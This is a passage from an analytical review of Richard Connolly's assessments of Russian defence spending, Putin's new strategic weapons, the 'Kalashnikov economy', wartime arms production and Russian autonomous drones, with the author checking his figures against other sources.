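If *s* is a quarter, the total falls to about $140 billion. If it is a half, the total falls to about $113 billion, which is still nearly twice the market-rate figure. Kofman and Connolly adjusted for imported military equipment when they ranked Russia fourth in the world, behind the United States, China and India, but their adjustment may not capture all the foreign parts and machinery used to make Russian weapons.

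In earlier work, Connolly and Sendstad found that Russian weapons prices were rising faster than prices in general, and Connolly and Boulègue warned that replacing imports made equipment more expensive. Both suggest that a rouble bought fewer weapons than the general rate implies. Military pay may have the opposite effect, since about a third of Russia's force were conscripts, who were presumably paid little even by Russian standards. A proper conversion would need separate rates for pay, weapons, fuel and construction.

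SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, still published figures at market exchange rates, including $65.1 billion for 2019, while acknowledging that they look low for the size of Russia's forces. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), which Kofman and Connolly had also criticised for using market rates, devoted a section of its *Military Expenditure* (2022) to purchasing power parity conversions. In 2025 it put Russia's 2024 spending at $145.9 billion at market rates and $462 billion at purchasing power parity, as The Moscow Times (2025) reported. Connolly was probably right that market rates greatly understate what Russia buys, but it is much less certain by how much.

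### Putin's "super weapons"

In March 2018 Putin unveiled five nuclear-capable weapons. Connolly assessed them, along with a sixth that emerged at about the same time, in his chapter of a Chatham House study by Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues (2021), *Advanced military technology in Russia*. Four have ranges of more than 5,000 kilometres:

- Sarmat is a very large intercontinental missile that should replace a Soviet one and could approach the United States over the South Pole.
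- Avangard is a glide vehicle that rides on a missile and then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere to avoid interception.
- Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead.
- Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with, in practical terms, unlimited range. It may have run into serious trouble after a suspected accident in August 2019.

The other two, Kinzhal and Tsirkon, have shorter ranges and can probably carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Kinzhal is an air-launched missile with a range of about 2,000 kilometres. Tsirkon is launched from ships and has a reported range of 500 to 1,000 kilometres.

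Connolly was impressed by how much the designers had got out of old technology. Avangard uses a Soviet missile and began as a Soviet project that Russia revived after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Kinzhal is a modified version of the ground-launched Iskander missile, carried by a modified MiG-31 interceptor. Combining two proven machines is cheaper and less risky than developing a new one.

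Connolly did not think the long-range weapons changed the nuclear balance. American missile defences were never designed to stop Russia's whole arsenal, so each country could already destroy the other. He considered Kinzhal and Tsirkon more important because they gave Russia new ways to strike ships and bases without using nuclear weapons.

Even with fast missiles, Russia can hit an aircraft carrier only if it finds the ship, tracks it and passes its position to the launcher in time. Connolly considered Russia's ability to do this underdeveloped, so the new missiles might be little better than slower ones at hitting a moving ship. Airfields and other fixed targets don't present this difficulty. He advised Western governments to concentrate on disrupting the sensors and command networks that Russian missiles depend on, rather than building a matching system for each Russian one, which could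 be wasteful. That advice follows from his argument, although he offers no cost comparison.

Connolly offers little evidence of what the new weapons cost Russia. Sergei Ivanov, defence minister from 2001 to 2007, said they had taken up about a fifth of the military research budget while he was minister. Connolly reasoned that because this budget had since grown, the programmes were unlikely to have crowded out others. But their cost could also have grown as they moved from drawings to flight tests.

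The dates forecast for Sarmat and Avangard have not proved very accurate. In 2018 Connolly and Boulègue wrote that Sarmat should enter service by 2020 if testing stayed on schedule, and that Avangard would "certainly not" be ready by 2019. In his 2021 chapter for Chatham House, Connolly reported that the first two Avangards had gone on duty at the end of 2019, and cited a Russian general's forecast that Sarmat would do so in 2022. In March 2026, in *Red Star Rising?*, he wrote that Sarmat had repeatedly failed tests and was "not yet fielded at meaningful scale". He cited a September 2024 report that one test had ended in an explosion in the silo. Russia had deployed Avangard only in very small numbers, and he considered its value mainly political.

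This fits his view in 2021 that the long-range weapons would not upset the nuclear balance, but it fits less well with his praise for the industry's inventiveness. The weapon that Russia did field put a new glide vehicle on an old missile, while the new heavy missile was years late. He and Sendstad had found the same pattern in 2016.

Connolly mentions artificial intelligence only twice in the chapter. Drawing on the analysts Dara Massicot and Edward Geist, he notes that advances in AI or underwater communications could let Poseidon open an era of autonomous undersea warfare. He also includes "systems utilizing AI" among the new designs coming out of Russian firms, without naming or assessing any. In 2018 he and Boulègue had expected autonomous systems to feature prominently in GPV 2027, but doubted that Russian military research could develop them. Margarita Konaev wrote the study's chapter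 on AI. Connolly shares responsibility only for the joint summary and recommendations, which cover AI briefly.

### The Kalashnikov economy

In a February 2021 abstract for the Russia Strategic Initiative, Connolly called Russia's economy a "Kalashnikov economy", after the rifle known for being simple and hard to break. He meant that it was "relatively unsophisticated and, in some ways, primitive" but durable, and that it put the security of the state and the regime ahead of market-driven growth.

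He traced it to the economic strategy that Moscow adopted after annexing Crimea. The abstract doesn't list the strategy's parts, but they are presumably the securitisation, Russification and diversification described in his 2018 book. It is unclear whether either his planned book on the Kalashnikov economy or *Russian Economic Power*, a title announced in 2021, has been published.

The abstract describes the system as durable but does not explain why. Connolly's other work suggests some reasons. The state protects its priorities when money is short. When it revised the 2015 budget during the recession, it cut several areas by more than 15 per cent but national defence by only 4.8 per cent, and it did not cut weapons procurement in nominal terms. Factories also find it easier to keep producing familiar designs. Kofman and Connolly argued that Moscow had let military spending level off partly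 to avoid the kind of burden that helped ruin the Soviet economy.

The claim that the arms industry had become more self-sufficient is the weakest part of the argument. Kofman and Connolly wrote in 2019 that sanctions and the break with Ukraine had made the industry much less dependent on imports. But a year earlier, Connolly and Boulègue had reported critical shortages of machine tools and microelectronics, and said that the industry's import-substitution programmes had been delayed until 2021. The industry had probably switched to other foreign suppliers for some of its imports, as the trade in electronics after 2014 suggests.

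The concept could also become too easy to defend, because it can explain Russia's success under pressure as durability and its failure as primitiveness. A real test requires outcomes that the concept rules out. It would count against the concept if a long fall in oil revenue forced Moscow to cut weapons orders before civilian spending, or if arms factories stood idle for lack of foreign parts that neither Russian nor Asian suppliers could replace. Survival while oil revenue is high would be much weaker evidence, because an economy less devoted to security might have survived too.

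## The war economy since 2022

After launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia faced far heavier sanctions than in 2014 and used up weapons faster than its factories could build them. Connolly has commented on both problems throughout the war, mostly in short quotes to journalists. He has consistently expected Russia to keep finding the money and weapons to fight, and has increasingly stressed the burden on ordinary Russians.

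### Could Russia pay for the war?

Two weeks into the invasion, Connolly told the Independent that Russia had built "an economy that's geared for conflict" (RUSI, *Russia built an economy like a fortress but the pain is real*, 2022). He gave his reasons at a CNAS conference that June (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2022). He said that GDP might shrink by as much as 10 per cent, but that Russia was still exporting oil and gas, with new or larger markets in China, India and Turkey. Military spending in the first four months of the year was double the planned level. He thought anyone expecting sanctions to wear down the arms industry would be disappointed, because its factories kept large reserves of components.

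Russia's economy shrank by far less than 10 per cent and soon grew again, and arms production rose. Connolly was right that Russia could keep fighting despite sanctions, which others had expected to stop it.

His predictions about equipment were less accurate. He counted about 250 modern tanks and 16 modern aircraft lost, and said Russia would not take long to replace them. That was reasonable for less than four months of losses, but as the war went on, Russia filled many of the gaps with old tanks. He expected the roughly 3,000 long-range missiles and other guided munitions Russia had fired to be harder to replace, but he later judged that industry had adapted most visibly in long-range weapons.

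About eighteen months into the war, Connolly estimated that military spending would far exceed $100 billion that year. He put it at 8 to 10 per cent of GDP, compared with 3 to 4 per cent before the war, according to RUSI's *The spiralling cost of war means growing economic pain for Russia*. In December 2026 he still put it at nearly 10 per cent. Boulègue forecast only that it would exceed 6 per cent in 2025. They may be counting different things, since the Kremlin also funds the war outside the defence budget, for example by having state banks lend to arms firms. Connolly's press comments don't define his measure, so it is hard to tell whether the share has risen since 2023.

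In May 2024 Putin appointed an economist, Andrei Belousov, as defence minister. Connolly said in RUSI's *Russian Economy* that Putin chose Belousov because he wanted someone good with numbers who could sustain the war over the long term. A year later Connolly gave a talk on whether Russia was moving from wartime adaptation to "hyper-militarization"; its title is listed on the Russia Strategic Initiative's *Project Connect* page (2025).

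In December 2025 Connolly told CNN that Russia could "just muddle along" as long as it kept pumping oil and selling it at a fairly reasonable price. RUSI's *Russia’s economy is struggling* (2025) records his conclusion that the economy would therefore not be a factor in Putin's thinking about the war. He did not say what price would be too low, so the forecast is hard to test.

Other analysts became gloomier during 2026:

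- In May, Charles Hecker, an associate fellow at RUSI, said in RUSI's *Russians are waking up to the economic catastrophe of Putin’s war* (2026) that almost every indicator was worsening and that Russia was probably already in recession.
- In September, Kolyandr (2026), in *Russia’s economy is slowly rotting*, wrote that the finance ministry produces a sober-looking budget every autumn, with a shrinking deficit and falling inflation, and that events then overtake it. He expected the same of the 2027 budget.
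- The same month, Kovaleva (2026), in *Russia’s elites pay ever greater price for Ukraine war*, described growing concern among the elite as Putin made big business bear the costs.
- In October, Stanimir Dobrev wrote in RUSI's *Ukraine Has Imposed a Kerosene Shortage on Russia* that Ukrainian strikes on refineries were draining the budget. More than a third of Russia's international airports had fuel supply problems.

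Dobrev's evidence of a kerosene shortage is most relevant to Connolly's condition about oil. The shortage shows that pumping oil is not enough to keep the economy running smoothly, but it doesn't show that the condition has failed, because a country short of kerosene can still export crude. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2026) agrees with Connolly that trade helps pay for the war, and therefore wants the West to end all trade with Russia.

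Connolly would be wrong if a shortage of money made Putin cut war spending or soften his terms for ending the war. A recession alone wouldn't prove him wrong, because he never said the economy was healthy. *Where does Russia stand after four years of full-scale war?* (Nixey, 2026) describes an economy under enormous pressure but a government that had not dropped any of its demands. The 2027 budget raises military spending again, to 17.1 trillion roubles, or 35 per cent of federal expenditure.

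That budget figure and Connolly's latest comments come from *The Telegraph* (2026), the Belarusian news site Charter'97's summary of a British newspaper article. He was more pessimistic than a year earlier. Arms firms were getting cheap loans and luring workers away with higher pay, leaving civilian industries short of labour and investment. Even official forecasts put growth at no more than 1 per cent a year. Connolly expected the return to a peacetime economy to be very difficult, because influential groups now had an interest in high defence spending. He said ordinary Russians would become poorer the longer Putin continued. This is closer to Hecker's view, but Connolly still did not predict a collapse.

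### "Red Star Rising?"

Connolly's fullest account of wartime arms production is *Red Star Rising?*, published in March 2026. He compares the state of each branch of the armed forces in early 2022, at the end of 2025, and in 2030 if current rates of production and repair continue.

Connolly concludes that Russia is achieving reconstitution without transformation. It is replacing what the war destroys, but not building a large force whose parts work together better and whose technology is more advanced and better connected than those of the army that invaded Ukraine. He expects Russia in 2030 to have a fairly small modern core and a much larger mass of old equipment, and still to be able to threaten NATO's eastern flank.

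Russia publishes no inventories, so Connolly combines open sources, including reference works on military equipment, photographic counts of losses by the website Oryx, Russian media reports, and Estonian and Ukrainian intelligence estimates. He describes his ranges as mid-range assessments that are indicative, not definitive.

His aircraft figures allow a simple check. Russia had 125 Su-34 strike aircraft in early 2022. Connolly estimates that it received 54 to 60 more by the end of 2025, and Oryx had recorded 42 destroyed by January 2026:

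125 + 54 − 42 = 137

125 + 60 − 42 = 143

A 2025 directory lists 142, a close match, though it may predate some of those deliveries. The directory figures for the Ka-52 attack helicopter are harder to explain. They rise from 116 to 135 despite 66 confirmed losses, which would have required 85 additional helicopters. Connolly gives no delivery figures for the Ka-52, but warns that directories can include aircraft that rarely fly.

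Connolly expects submarines to remain Russia's main strength at sea. Only one shipyard, Sevmash, builds nuclear-powered submarines, so Russia will renew the fleet slowly without expanding it much. He thinks the navy would probably be the first service to lose funding if money ran short.

### Tanks and guns

Connolly estimates that Russia had 2,800 to 3,300 tanks in service before the invasion, and cites a common estimate of 6,000 to 8,000 for total stocks. It is unclear whether that total includes the tanks in service, because he gives it while describing the reserve. By the end of 2025 Russia had probably lost well over 4,000 tanks. Its factories could build or deeply modernise 300 to 500 a year.

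Most modernised tanks were already part of the stock, so only newly built ones add to it. Because Connolly doesn't separate the two, the table covers a range from no new tanks to 500 a year for four years.

| | If 6,000–8,000 includes tanks in service | If it covers only stored tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, early 2022 | 6,000–8,000 | 8,800–11,300 |
| Plus new production | 0–2,000 | 0–2,000 |
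| Minus losses | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Calculated stock, end of 2025 | 2,000–6,000 | 4,800–9,300 |
| Connolly's estimate, end of 2025 | 4,000–5,000 | 4,000–5,000 |

Connolly's estimate fits comfortably if the pre-war total includes the tanks in service. If it doesn't, thousands of tanks are probably missing from the calculation. Some of them may be stored vehicles beyond plausible repair, which his closing figure excludes.

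His forecast for 2030 is harder to accept. He expects the total number of armoured vehicles, including stored ones, to stay at 19,000 to 21,000 because production and refurbishment will offset losses. But refurbishing a stored vehicle can't increase a total that already includes it. Wartime tank losses have averaged about 1,000 a year, while production is at most 500, so the tank fleet would remain stable only if losses fell sharply. Four more years at those rates would leave 2,000 to 3,000 tanks at the start of 2030. Connolly accepts that the overall fleet will probably be smaller if the war drags on.

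The artillery has a similar problem. Stocks of five main types of towed gun fell from about 10,900 in 2022 to 4,900 in 2025, partly because Russia was stripping them for barrels. At that rate they would run out in about two and a half years. In the scenario Connolly considers most likely, Russia keeps 4,000 to 5,000 guns in the field until 2030 by drawing further on storage. That would require using up the stored guns more slowly, and he says the pace did slow in 2025.

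Some analysts think Russia is already weaker than Connolly suggests. RUSI's *Russia is Losing* describes Russia's conventional forces as depleted and predicts that the country will be desperate rather than resurgent. Connolly's own figures support part of that argument, because they show that Russia is using up equipment faster than it can replace it.

### Missiles, drones and "good enough" weapons

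Many of the production figures for long-range weapons come from Ukraine, which has an interest in emphasising the threat. Connolly acknowledges this but considers the estimates consistent with the size of Russia's attacks.

| Weapon | Estimated output | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Iskander-M ballistic missile | 60–70 a month | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Kinzhal air-launched missile | 10–15 a month | Ukrainian intelligence |
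| Kh-101 cruise missile | 60–70 a month | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Iskander-K cruise missile | 20–30 a month | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Kalibr cruise missile | 25–30 a month | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Shahed-type drones, 2025 | up to about 2,700 a month | Estonian intelligence |
| Shahed-type drones, January 2026 | about 500 a day | Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky |

The figures for the three cruise missiles add up to 1,260 to 1,560 a year, which is consistent with the about 1,300 cruise missiles Russia fired in 2025. However, the number fired also comes from leaked Ukrainian intelligence documents, so it does not independently confirm the total.

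The number of launches is a better check on the drone estimates. Zelensky's figure of 500 a day implies about 15,000 a month. According to Charter'97, Russia launched an average of nearly 6,000 long-range drones a month in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice the Estonian production estimate for 2025 but well under half of Zelensky's. Russia may have been stockpiling drones, or 500 a day may have been a peak. Connolly suspected that Zelensky's figure might include decoys or reflect political messaging.

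Russia fires cheap drones, expensive missiles and decoys together so that Ukraine uses up scarce interceptors. Connolly calls this a rational adaptation and expects the Kremlin to apply the same thinking elsewhere, by loosening testing rules and basing designs on whatever parts factories can get. In a war of attrition, he argues, the 1,001st drone that works 80 per cent of the time may be worth more than the 100th that works 99 per cent.

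One reliable drone is better than one cheap drone, but cheap drones can be the better choice if there are enough of them to overwhelm the defence. Suppose Ukraine can shoot down 900 drones in one raid. It would destroy all of a batch of 100 drones that are 99 per cent reliable, while the 1,001st cheap drone would arrive after the interceptors had run out and have an 80 per cent chance of working. Below that threshold, the cheaper drone is better value if it costs less than 0.80 / 0.99, or about 81 per cent, of the price of the better one. The argument is weaker for submarines and combat aircraft, where a failure can also kill a trained crew.

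### China, Iran and North Korea

Connolly describes Russia's foreign partners as a network of enablers, each supplying something different. China, the most important, supplies electronics, machine tools and chemicals, and its payment and shipping networks help Russian firms trade despite sanctions. Estonian intelligence estimated that about 80 per cent of the foreign parts reaching Russia came through China. Connolly points out that China has avoided an open military alliance and doesn't transfer advanced weapons systems, which limits how much its support can improve Russian forces.

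Iran supplied the Shahed drone and, more importantly, showed Russia how to mass-produce a simple weapon from parts available around the world. Russia now makes its own version at Yelabuga in Tatarstan.

North Korea sent artillery ammunition, which let Russian factories concentrate on other weapons. Connolly treats North Korea as a lesser partner, but this may understate its role in supplying shells. He cites Ukrainian intelligence estimates that in 2024 Russia produced about 2 million rounds in its two main calibres and imported about 2.7 million from North Korea.

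Components that Russia obtains through China may have been made elsewhere. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar (2026) examined Ukrainian records of 705 processors, memory units and sensors recovered from Russian drones. Companies based in the United States made about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory units, while Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of all the components. This is compatible with Connolly's account, because Bondar also considers China the main channel through which Western chips reach Russia. The findings do mean that Western governments can put pressure on manufacturers as well as on middlemen.

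### AI and the case for transformation

Connolly doesn't discuss AI or autonomous weapons in *Red Star Rising?* or in his quoted press comments since 2022. This is a serious gap in an argument about technological change, because Russian forces have changed most in their use of drones.

Bondar's study appeared a month later and drew on Russian policy documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. Her strongest challenge to Connolly is the V2U, a small attack drone that she thinks Russia has probably used in combat without human control. It carries an American Nvidia computing module and software that can recognise vehicles and people. Drones that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other communication link, so no operator could have steered them and there was no control signal to jam.

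The evidence that V2Us cooperate in swarms is weaker. Bondar describes seven of them leaving their planned route in May 2025, circling a group of vehicles and civilians, and then attacking together. But V2Us recovered that June and July still had modems, so human control is harder to rule out in this case. She also acknowledges that she is inferring that the drones recognise each other by markings on their wings. She gives no production figures for the V2U, and Connolly's definition of transformation requires scale.

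The Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, meets that requirement more clearly. Volunteers developed it in garages before the state paid for mass production. An operator chooses the target, and simple image-tracking software can complete the attack if jamming cuts the connection. The software follows a contrasting, moving shape without identifying it. According to Bondar, all the mass-produced versions have basic AI functions. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the more sophisticated Lancet. The first Molniyas cost around $300 each, while a Lancet costs about $50,000.

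In 2018 Connolly and Boulègue doubted that Russian military research could develop autonomous systems. Kronshtadt, a large drone maker dependent on state contracts, had promised coordinated swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it had fielded any. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Its record suggests that Connolly and Boulègue were right about the established industry, but they didn't anticipate that volunteers and imported civilian chips would offer another route to autonomous systems.

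Russia has also changed how it organises drone warfare. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, a combat unit and training centre, and in 2025 it created a separate Unmanned Systems Forces branch. Ukrainian units reported better Russian coordination and more attacks on the antennas and supply lines that their own drones depended on. Connolly thinks Russia has yet to demonstrate this kind of integration.

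His thesis therefore holds up well for tanks, ships and aircraft, but is too sweeping for drones. He nearly concedes this when he calls the Shahed production line "potentially transformative". He could reply that he ruled out only "broad-based" breakthroughs. Bondar herself finds narrow autonomy at the front, not across the whole force. But a method based mainly on counting vehicles and missiles will miss improvements in software, since a drone that can find its own target counts the same as one that can't.
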